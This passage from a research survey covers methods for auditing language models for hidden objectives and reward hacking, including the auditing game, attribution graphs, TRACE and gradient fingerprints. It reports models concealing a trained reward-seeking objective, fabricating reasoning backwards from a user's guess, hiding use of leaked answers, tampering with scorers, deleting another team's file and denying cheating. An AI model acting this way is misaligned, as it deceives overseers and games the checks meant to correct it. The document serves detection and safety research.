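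Riggs doubted that the search had found all the relevant features. It covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward differences, out of about 160,000, and the autoencoders for later layers worked poorly. A commenter asked whether reading high-scoring answers and editing them would have revealed the same cues. Riggs replied that features also reveal accidental changes, such as removing a full stop while shortening an answer. This helps with checking edits, but the study did not compare the two approaches.

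Some later work looks for unknown cues in the preferences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* applies sparse autoencoders to seven preference datasets and describes the features that explain people's choices. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) does the same for language models that judge answers. In its tests, autoencoders gave more interpretable features than the alternatives and predicted the judgements about as well. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds sparse features into the reward model itself. These methods can reveal a cue nobody suspected, but a person must still decide whether it is a proxy, since caveats, for example, may be padding in a recipe but essential in advice about medicines.

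## Tracing hidden reward-seeking through a language model's internal features

When a reward model favours certain cues, a chatbot trained on it may learn each cue as a separate habit, or it may learn more generally to do whatever reward models score highly. The two kinds of chatbot look alike on familiar prompts, since both will pad their answers if padding earns reward. But the first will ignore a new cue until further training rewards it, while the second may exploit the cue after only reading about it. To tell them apart in advance, an auditor has to look inside the chatbot as well as the reward model.

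### A model trained to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a chatbot with a hidden objective, so that auditors could practise on a fault the organisers already knew about. They define a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in a wide variety of settings, including some that never came up in training. The objective is hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked.

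The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and invented 52 errors that reward models might make. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model wrote abstracts, memos, chat logs and other documents about these errors, and many of the documents referred to an invented Oxford University study. Further training on the documents taught Haiku about the errors, but it exploited them about as often as before. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning.

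The researchers used the other five errors as a test, measuring how often the model exploited each one when it could. This rate rose substantially, although no stage of training had rewarded exploiting these errors. The model also exploited errors described for the first time in a prompt. After it was given a set of news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor code blocks, it put a needless code block into an answer about solar panels. Articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, had less effect, so the model had not just become more suggestible. When the researchers left out the invented documents but kept the rest of the training, the model exploited errors much less.

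At first the model sometimes admitted what it was doing. To prevent this, the researchers made one of the 47 errors a severe penalty for answers that mention flaws in reward training. They also expanded the reinforcement learning to include prompts designed to make the model confess.

### The auditing game

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The organisers asked them to explain the model's habit of ending a poem with an extra rhyme about the poem itself, and to list other behaviours with the same cause. This habit was one of the five held-out errors. A team succeeded if it traced the habit to known errors in reward models and named more than 90 percent of those errors.

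Teams 1, 2 and 3 all had the model's weights and a sample of its training data. About one in 10,000 texts in the main part of that sample came from the invented documents, and each team made its breakthrough by finding them. The table shows how long this took, both in hours when at least one team member was working and in total hours worked by all members.

| Team | Access | Route to the documents | Hours | Total researcher hours |
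|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | An internal feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviours and prefilled answers, then the internal feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Never found them | More than 14 | More than 70 |

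A single researcher on Team 1 found the documents. They gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then read through the features that were most active at the full stop. After almost 200 features, they reached one whose strongest examples in the training data were the invented documents. Reading the features at the word "behaviors" would have been much quicker.

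Team 2 first catalogued strange answers by chatting with the model. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and examined features with similar directions. One of these led the team to private reasoning that the organisers had forgotten to delete from the training examples. The team then wrote the opening words of the model's answers in the same format, a technique called prefilling, and this drew out more odd behaviours. When the team listed all the behaviours in a prompt, the eighth most active feature was one for reward-model errors.

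Although Team 3 had the model's weights, it used no internal features and only sampled text. It prefilled the model's answers with the start of a private plan about what not to mention. Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team search terms for the data. The team was about to search for these terms when it found the documents by searching for an invented person's name that the document generator had overused.

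Internal features produced the fastest solution, but all the successful teams had access to the training data. Team 4, which did not, named fewer than 15 percent of the behaviours. Its members also came from outside Anthropic, so lack of data may not be the only reason they failed. With four teams of different sizes, the times are weak evidence about which method is better. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team, which the organisers split after its first member solved the game before most of the others were awake.

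Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the study, describes a later check that weakened the result. The researchers had thought that Team 1's feature revealed something the model had learned and concealed. They then used Team 1's sentence as the query for a semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and one of the invented documents came 20th. The search used a small separate model, not the one under audit. The feature may have responded to Team 1's sentence only because both the sentence and the documents discuss misbehaving AI.

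Internal features had a clearer advantage when the search started from the misbehaviour itself. A search for texts similar to an omelette recipe with chocolate returns other recipes, whereas the features active while the model writes that recipe include some for reward-model errors. Marks and colleagues found two more such features at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. These two were among only 83 features active there in more than 90 percent of 100 ordinary conversations. An auditor could review all 83 in an afternoon, but the researchers thought of looking there only after they had seen one of the two.

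### How an attribution graph is built

An active feature may have no influence on the answer. Marks and colleagues tested for influence by strengthening and weakening features one at a time. Features for reward-model errors had large effects on biased answers, but strengthening a feature often made the biased answer less likely, not more. The researchers could not explain this and ranked the features by the size of their effect, ignoring its direction.

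An attribution graph traces, step by step, how a model's internal features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons then processes it at each position. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to replace these blocks. This relative of the sparse autoencoder uses features to predict each block's output. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

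The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore copy the attention patterns from the original model and add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to predict. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently, and nobody can interpret the error nodes.

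With attention fixed, features affect each other linearly. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to a target feature $t$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

and the total input to the target is the sum of its edges,

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

The target is active if this total exceeds a threshold. Since $w_{s\to t}$ is the gradient of $h_t$ with respect to $a_s$, each edge is a gradient times an activation. Integrated gradients would give the same score from a baseline where the source is inactive. Completeness holds at every feature in the graph.

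*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppose, using invented figures, that a feature for saying "Austin" has three inputs. Features for Texas have an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5, so they contribute 2. Features for naming a capital contribute 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and an error node contributes 0.3. The total is 3.5, and more than half of it comes from Texas. The researchers then use the same calculation to find what activated the Texas features, and they find an edge from Dallas.

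Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes remain, and the researchers group by hand those with related meanings.

In the last step, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They choose the groups and labels before seeing the results, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the outcome. In the Dallas example, suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". To suppress a feature, the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value rather than to zero, so the output may change by more than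 the feature had contributed.

### Three graphs of a hidden objective

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to the hidden-objectives model. They trained a transcoder with 10 million features on ordinary text and the invented documents, but no conversations. One feature was active almost only in passages about the Oxford study or the errors it described.

They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as conversations with an assistant. The feature was active in all 100, whatever the subject. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five related features were active in 19 to 100 percent of the conversations but at most 3 percent of the plain texts. The researchers conclude that training had tied the idea of reward-model errors to the assistant's role in general.

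This would make the features hard to find by comparing hacked answers with normal ones. The IR³ method, for example, flags a feature of the reward when it contributes unusually heavily to hacked answers. A similar rule applied to this policy might miss a feature that is active in every conversation. Something else in the prompt must determine which error the model exploits, and the graphs show what it was in three cases.

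In the first, the model wrote a one-line poem and then wrote "And" to begin an extra rhyme about the task. The graph for that word shows the assistant format activating the reward-bias features. These features and features for poetry together activated features for adding a postscript to a finished text.

The second prompt asked for top law schools. After a sensible list, the model nearly always added an irrelevant reminder to vote or to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime. The reward-bias features and features for law together promoted phrases such as "by the way", as well as features for contacting the authorities and for civic duty.

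In the third case, the model answered "Chocolate" when asked to name, in one word, the best ingredient to put in a soup. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the reward-bias features in each case.

| Behaviour | Rewarded in training? | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra rhyme after a poem | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advice to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advice to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
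| Best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

Of 50 sampled continuations of the law-school prompt, 49 contained one of the two reminders before suppression and only 3 did afterwards, so chance cannot explain the difference. The extra rhyme and the 9-1-1 advice are more informative results, because training had never rewarded either. The model had only been trained on text saying that reward models rate them highly, and both depended heavily on features that represent this information.

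In the chocolate graph, by contrast, the path from the reward-bias features to the answer was weak, and most of the support for "chocolate" came from other pathways. Features for herbs and other unrelated recipe items promoted it directly. Lindsey and colleagues infer that training had created a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes, in addition to the general tendency to please reward models. Suppressing the reward-bias features still changed the answer, possibly because the researchers pushed the features' activations below zero or because "vegetables" was a close second.

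One answer can therefore come from both a habit and a general objective. If a developer removed only the reward-bias features, the habit might remain, and the model could still suggest chocolate in other recipes. Training away the chocolate habit would leave the general objective that produced the rhymes.

The analysts knew the objective before they started, so they knew which answers to examine and could recognise the Oxford study when a feature responded to it. The transcoder also learned its features partly from the invented documents, which described the objective outright. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the method would find a subtler goal that no training text spells out. The three graphs are good evidence of how this model's objective affected its answers, but they don't measure an auditor's chance of discovering such an objective.

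### An answer worked out backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also found a suspicious pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that nobody had trained to misbehave for the experiment. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. In the prompt, the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot directly compute that cosine, but it wrote out what looked like a calculation, with 0.8 as the intermediate value.

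In the attribution graph, features for the user's suggested answer, 4, combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5 to produce 4/5, or 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer to a value that would lead to it. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

The researchers confirmed this by changing the user's suggestion, and each time the written reasoning arrived at the new one. Given a square root it could compute, Haiku reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. Given the cosine problem without a suggestion, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

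Someone who checked only the original answer might have missed the problem, because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.76, which rounds to 0.8. An auditor who already suspected the problem could expose it by changing the suggestion, without a graph or any access to internal features. The graph also shows how the suggestion entered the calculation.

This resembles Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models gave high scores to agreement with users' wrong suggestions. Reward training may have encouraged the behavior, but the graph cannot confirm that. The graph also doesn't explain why the model used the suggestion at all, since that depends on attention, which the method copies without explaining. Lindsey and colleagues also expected a result like this when they chose the prompt.

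### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Each graph explains only one token of one answer. It cannot show why a feature stayed inactive, so it would not explain, for example, why a model failed to refuse a request.

Another of their cases shows how much the fixed attention patterns can hide. Haiku started giving harmful instructions in response to a disguised request, then refused when it began a new sentence. The researchers switched off features that mark a new sentence. This made the model refuse more directly when attention was fixed, but it kept complying when attention could change in response to the edit. The graph was missing the important part of the mechanism.

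For these reasons, they warn that a failure to find problems would give only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. For example, suppose an auditor puts the chance of a hidden objective at 20 percent and expects graphs to expose it a quarter of the time if it exists. If the graphs reveal nothing, the chance falls only to about 16 percent. A positive finding can be much stronger evidence, because the auditor can test it by suppressing the features.

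The auditing game had a related gap. Its only target was a model with hidden reward-seeking, so the game could not measure how often auditors wrongly flag a harmless model. In a 2026 game, Anthropic asked a human auditor, assisted by an automated one, to pick out three models trained to sabotage from a group that also included two benign ones.

### Replications and later audits

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the hidden-objectives model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. The new model also exploited held-out errors, and its objective was harder to draw out. Marks and colleagues got their model to mention reward-model errors in 1.2 percent of attempts by having it write the user's side of the conversation, and in 11.4 percent by having it continue a third-person description of the assistant.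 Both techniques almost always failed on the new model.

The replication then used a ready-made sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. Among the 20 features most active at the marker opening the assistant's turn, one was also active on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited an error, for example by adding an unnecessary decimal place, recommending a film or reminding the user to vote. This partly answers the objection that the original features were easy to find because the original autoencoder had been trained on the documents. But in the unmodified Llama model, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual meaning would not have seemed suspicious. The researchers did not run a new game and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the answer.

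At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a cheaper method that scores each feature's effect on a whole answer without building a graph. If $a_t$ is the model's activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the answer's loss (its negative log-probability), the score is

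$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

A feature's attribution score estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the feature were set to its average value. For each prompt, the researchers averaged the scores over the prompt and subtracted the average for a good answer from the average for a bad one. They did this with 35 pairs of answers from a model that had begun to misbehave more widely after being trained to give inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

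The 100 features with the highest scores included more that could change the behaviour than the 100 whose activations differed most between the faulty model and a sound one. This supports the choice in IR³ to compare contributions instead of activations. However, the first list came from comparing answers and the second from comparing models, so the type of score may not explain the whole advantage.

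The same feature, which responds to outraged political writing, ranked first in both cases. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53 percent and undesirable endorsements by 40 percent. An auditor looking for the cause of excessive agreement would probably not have guessed this feature. The method still needs examples of the bad behaviour, as did the searches of reward models by Beigi, Song and their colleagues.

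Developers have begun using these tools on new production models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among the methods Anthropic tried to assess the model's alignment. Automated auditors have had mixed results. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an agent solved the original auditing game in 13 percent of runs under standard settings.

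*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second language model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent without needing access to internal features. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, but three other tools raised them to 14 or 15.

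The agent's success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. It did best on models trained, like the hidden-objectives model, on documents describing the behaviour. No tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on models that had learned from demonstrations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. The original game may therefore have been easier than an audit of a model that learned reward hacking in ordinary training.

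Some missed behaviours may also have been weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with an unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only 7 showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and did so clearly more often than the unmodified model. The main AuditBench results come from versions based on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

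One of the 14 behaviours was a form of reward hacking. When a programming problem was impossible, the model wrote code that contained the expected test results and presented it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder surfaced closely related features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but did not check whether the model was hard-coding the test results.

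## Detecting reward hacking in reasoning models, in research and in production

The AuditBench model that hard-coded test results left evidence in its code, but a reasoning model can hide a hack better. It writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and developers often train it with a checker that scores only the final answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a checker can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. If the answer has leaked into the prompt, the model can copy it and write a plausible solution around it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's guess.

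*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that was given a chessboard puzzle. The correct answer, 0, appeared before the puzzle, formatted as the question's number. In its reasoning, the model arrived at 2, then concluded that the answer was 0. Someone who didn't know that the prompt contained the answer might think the model had corrected a mistake.

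The usual safeguard is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the reasoning and judges whether it is genuine. The monitor can detect only what the text reveals, so researchers have begun to measure what the answer depended on.

### TRACE: cutting the reasoning short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues assume that hacking a task is easier than solving it. A model that solves the task needs most of its reasoning to reach the answer, while a model that copies the answer could give it almost at once. Their method, TRACE, measures how early in its reasoning a model can give an answer that passes the checker.

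The method takes a prompt, the model's response and the checker from training. A program keeps only the first part of the reasoning, adds text that ends the reasoning, and makes the model answer immediately. For mathematics, it samples five answers at each cut and records the share that pass. For code, it samples one program and records the share of tests it passes, or full marks if the program exploits a flaw in the checker. If $\bar R(p)$ is the average reward when the model keeps a fraction $p$ of its reasoning, the TRACE score is the area under the curve:

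$$T = \int_0^1 \bar R(p)\,dp.$$

These invented figures show how the score separates two responses that both end in a correct answer.

| Response | 0% kept | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept | 100% kept | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Copies the answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

The method counts a response as hacked if its score exceeds the same model's average score before reinforcement learning. It is a form of occlusion that hides the end of the reasoning rather than a patch of an image. A high score shows that the answer did not depend on the hidden part, but does not show what it did depend on. An easy question can also produce a high score.

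The researchers tested TRACE on small open models that they had trained with planted loopholes. In mathematics, they either disguised the answer as a problem number or made the checker accept any negative number. In programming, they either included a full solution with an instruction not to use it or made the checker accept any program containing the word "else". To find out which responses relied on a leaked answer, they replaced that answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed. For the faulty checkers, they marked the same responses again with a sound checker.

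The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1 in mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter text monitor levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored less than 0.1. TRACE's score also rose above 0.8 in mathematics when only about a quarter of the training problems had leaked answers.

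The checker that accepted negative numbers shows why the text monitor struggled. Some models reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result, so their reasoning contained almost nothing suspicious. TRACE caught them because their answers at early cuts were already negative and the faulty checker accepted them. An auditor doesn't need to know about the flaw, since TRACE scores the early answers with the same checker.

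Wang, Joshi and colleagues also tried to discover a loophole automatically. They sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups. The model identified the leaked problem numbers, but failed to when a text monitor had sorted the responses. However, the researchers had told the model in the prompt that hacked cases typically had hints at the beginning of the question. This gave away much of the answer, so the test is weak evidence that TRACE can uncover a loophole nobody suspects.

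TRACE fails when there is no reasoning to cut. The smallest model learned to exploit the "else" loophole without writing any reasoning, so neither TRACE nor the monitor could assess it. Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem because a model can guess the answer immediately and add the reasoning afterwards. A model that tends to keep reasoning after it has found the answer will also get high TRACE scores for honest work. If the original model already uses leaked answers, the threshold will be too high.

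The assumption that hacking takes less effort doesn't always hold either. When the researchers replaced a leaked answer of 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, the model took longer to learn the hack and had to write out more of it. The large text monitor was then better at catching it, so the two methods may complement each other. The researchers expect that if developers penalised high TRACE scores during training, a model would learn to reveal the copied answer only at the end of its reasoning.

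### Gradient fingerprints

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) look for signs of reward hacking in a model's gradients. They hypothesize that copying an answer and working it out involve different computations, which produce different gradients even when the written reasoning looks similar.

A gradient fingerprint measures how the loss changes with the model's weights, while heat maps use gradients with respect to the model's input. The fingerprint therefore summarises how training on a particular response would alter the model, but it cannot show where the leaked answer is in the prompt.

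The method needs the model's weights and a collection of prompts and responses. It first selects the five layers that change the activations most and adds a small set of trainable weights, $\phi$, to each. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$ with tokens $y_t$, it then computes the gradient

$$g = \nabla_\phi\Big(-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

This gradient $g$ has too many entries to compare conveniently, so the program multiplies it by a fixed random matrix $M$ to reduce it to 1,024 numbers. It then scales the result to length 1, which gives the fingerprint $F = Mg/\lVert Mg\rVert$. A clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups. A judge (a language model in the experiments) reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decides which group is mostly hacks.

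Each response then gets a score between 0 and 1. With $d^-$ its squared distance from the centre of the hacked group and $d^+$ its squared distance from the centre of the honest group,

$$S = \frac{e^{-d^-}}{e^{-d^+} + e^{-d^-}}.$$

A response with squared distances of 0.5 from the hacked centre and 0.9 from the honest one would score 0.60, so it is somewhat more likely to be a hack than honest.

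The researchers used the mathematics and programming tasks from the TRACE experiments, in which the answers were leaked. They added AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic problems that has no planted leak but lets a model guess. They counted a correct AR-LSAT answer as hacked if GPT-5 judged that the reasoning did not support it. Gradient fingerprints had F1 scores of about 0.8 on AR-LSAT, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for a text monitor. On the programming tasks, the scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, respectively.

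In mathematics, TRACE reached at most 0.53 early in training, and the text monitor reached at most 0.43. The next table compares gradient fingerprints with two simpler ways of clustering the same responses.

| Training step | Gradient fingerprints | Model activations | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

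The gradients seem to add information that the activations and the text lack. Hacked and honest responses were also similar in length, so the method was probably not just measuring verbosity. But its performance collapsed at step 20, when 92 percent of responses were hacked, because the clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of more equal size. Wang, Pham and colleagues consider this less important in practice, since a developer would want to catch hacking earlier, but an auditor who receives a finished model cannot test it earlier in training.

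The F1 scores are also hard to interpret on their own, because the researchers do not say whether the scores are for detecting hacked or honest responses. In one AR-LSAT sample from step 5, 226 of 258 responses were hacked. A detector that flagged every response would score 0.93 for finding hacks, higher than the 0.83 reported for gradient fingerprints at that step. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing detectors than for judging how well any one of them would work.

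Labelling the groups introduces another error. In programming, the language model judged 94 to 100 percent of the responses it read from the honest group to be honest, but only 55 to 59 percent of that group were honest according to the test with a wrong hint. The labels still correctly identified which group was more honest, though that group contained many hacks.

Even an imperfect detector can improve training. The researchers stopped training before hacking took over, sampled new responses with correct answers, and used a detector to choose which ones to train on next. The table gives accuracy in percent. In mathematics and programming, an answer counted as correct only if it did not depend on the leak.

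| Training | Mathematics | Programming | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Further training without a filter | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Gradient fingerprints | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Training without leaked answers | 48.4 | 36.5 | not applicable |

Gradient fingerprints did best on all three tasks but recovered well under half of the accuracy gap between the starting model and one trained without leaks. They also had the benefit of labelled examples, which TRACE does not need. The method took 2.8 minutes per response, so monitoring a busy chatbot with it would take a lot of compute.

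Other internal signals may give earlier warning. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with an incomplete test suite that it could trick. The share of tests passed rose to 0.86 on this suite, but on the full suite it peaked at 0.49 and fell to 0.12. At each stage, the researchers asked the model whether a given program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit the tests. Before hacking became common, its answers showed growing knowledge of the difference between being correct and passing the tests. This knowledge predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate did.

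The researchers also found directions in the activations that represented this knowledge. Removing them reduced hacking and largely preserved coding ability, so the directions probably contribute to hacking. They do not show whether a particular answer is a hack, because a model can represent how to cheat without cheating.

### Giving the reward model an attribution

Like a text monitor, a reward model that reads only the response can miss what the answer depended on. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) show in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that such a reward model can encourage a chatbot to hide this dependence. They gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use the solutions. The reward model lowered the score of responses that admitted using them, but still gave a high score to responses that reached the same correct answer without admitting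 it.

The effect appeared even before further training. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Compared with taking a single response, this raised accuracy from 74.7 to 93.3 percent, while the share of responses that acknowledged using the solutions fell from 2.2 to 1.2 percent. In a second task, the chatbot had to choose a pronoun for a person in a sentence mentioning a profession, without relying on gender stereotypes. Selecting by reward raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.9 to 73.1 percent.

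To correct this, Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model a simple causal attribution. They replaced the solution in the prompt with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and asked the chatbot again. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the chatbot had used the forbidden information. The reward model could then give the response a lower score even if the chatbot had concealed this.

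The researchers tried two rules for adding the admission. The broad rule added it whenever the two answers differed. The narrow rule added it only if the original answer was correct or stereotypical and the new one was not. When they selected the best of 16 responses, the narrow rule closed 39 percent of the gap between the chatbot with the solutions and the chatbot without them, and 65 percent of the corresponding gap for stereotypes. The broad rule closed 9 and 25 percent of the same gaps, respectively.

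They also used the reward models' rankings to train new chatbots. The table gives the percentage of problems on which a chatbot used the forbidden information without saying so, based on the majority of 16 responses.

| Chatbot | Algebra, 8B reward model | Algebra, 27B reward model | Pronouns, 8B reward model | Pronouns, 27B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.6 | 27.6 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
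| Ordinary reward | 35.8 | 39.0 | 12.4 | 26.0 |
| Broad rule | 33.5 | 34.6 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Narrow rule | 29.9 | 34.3 | 4.4 | 15.2 |

Attribution reduced concealment in every column compared with the ordinary reward. In algebra, however, the chatbots still concealed more than before training. When each chatbot gave only its most likely response, both rules slightly increased concealment in algebra with the larger reward model.

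This method makes a confirming edit to the prompt for every answer, so someone must know in advance which part to change. A developer who knows that the solution has leaked into the prompt could remove it. The method is more useful when the forbidden information has to stay in the prompt, as a person's profession often does.

### What is known about released models

Published figures on reward hacking in released models come from observing the models' behavior. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. A Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives the rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

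| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect as cheating. One agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. That deletion is visible without feature attribution, but the reported cheating rates don't measure how often a model reached an acceptable result by relying on something it should have ignored.

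The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates from 7.8 percent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The institute counted actions such as searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the task as cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. Reading their reasoning did not expose all the cheating either. The institute's rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

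Behavioural tests usually rely on people or language models to recognise a hack, and both can be unreliable (Efroni, 2026). Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead builds detectable loopholes into computer tasks, so that a program can record whether an agent used them. The count is reliable for those loopholes but leaves out hacks that the designers did not anticipate.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models. The interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Because these tools describe internal activity, they are not a form of input attribution.

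There is very little public evidence of input attribution detecting reward hacking in a deployed frontier model. The experiments with TRACE and gradient fingerprints used much smaller models, mostly with loopholes the researchers had planted. Developers may have found cases they have not published, and outside auditors cannot compute gradients for a model whose weights are private.

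## Experiments with planted proxies

Researchers plant a proxy in the training data to measure how often attribution misses a proxy that a model uses or highlights one that it does not use, because case studies cannot show these error rates. They train some models that rely on the planted proxy and others that do not, then compute attributions for both. A reliable method should highlight the proxy only in the models that rely on it.

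Greydanus and colleagues' hint-pixel experiment was an early example, and heat maps did well in it. Later experiments with X-rays, photographs and text mostly gave less encouraging results.

### Checking that a model relies on the proxy

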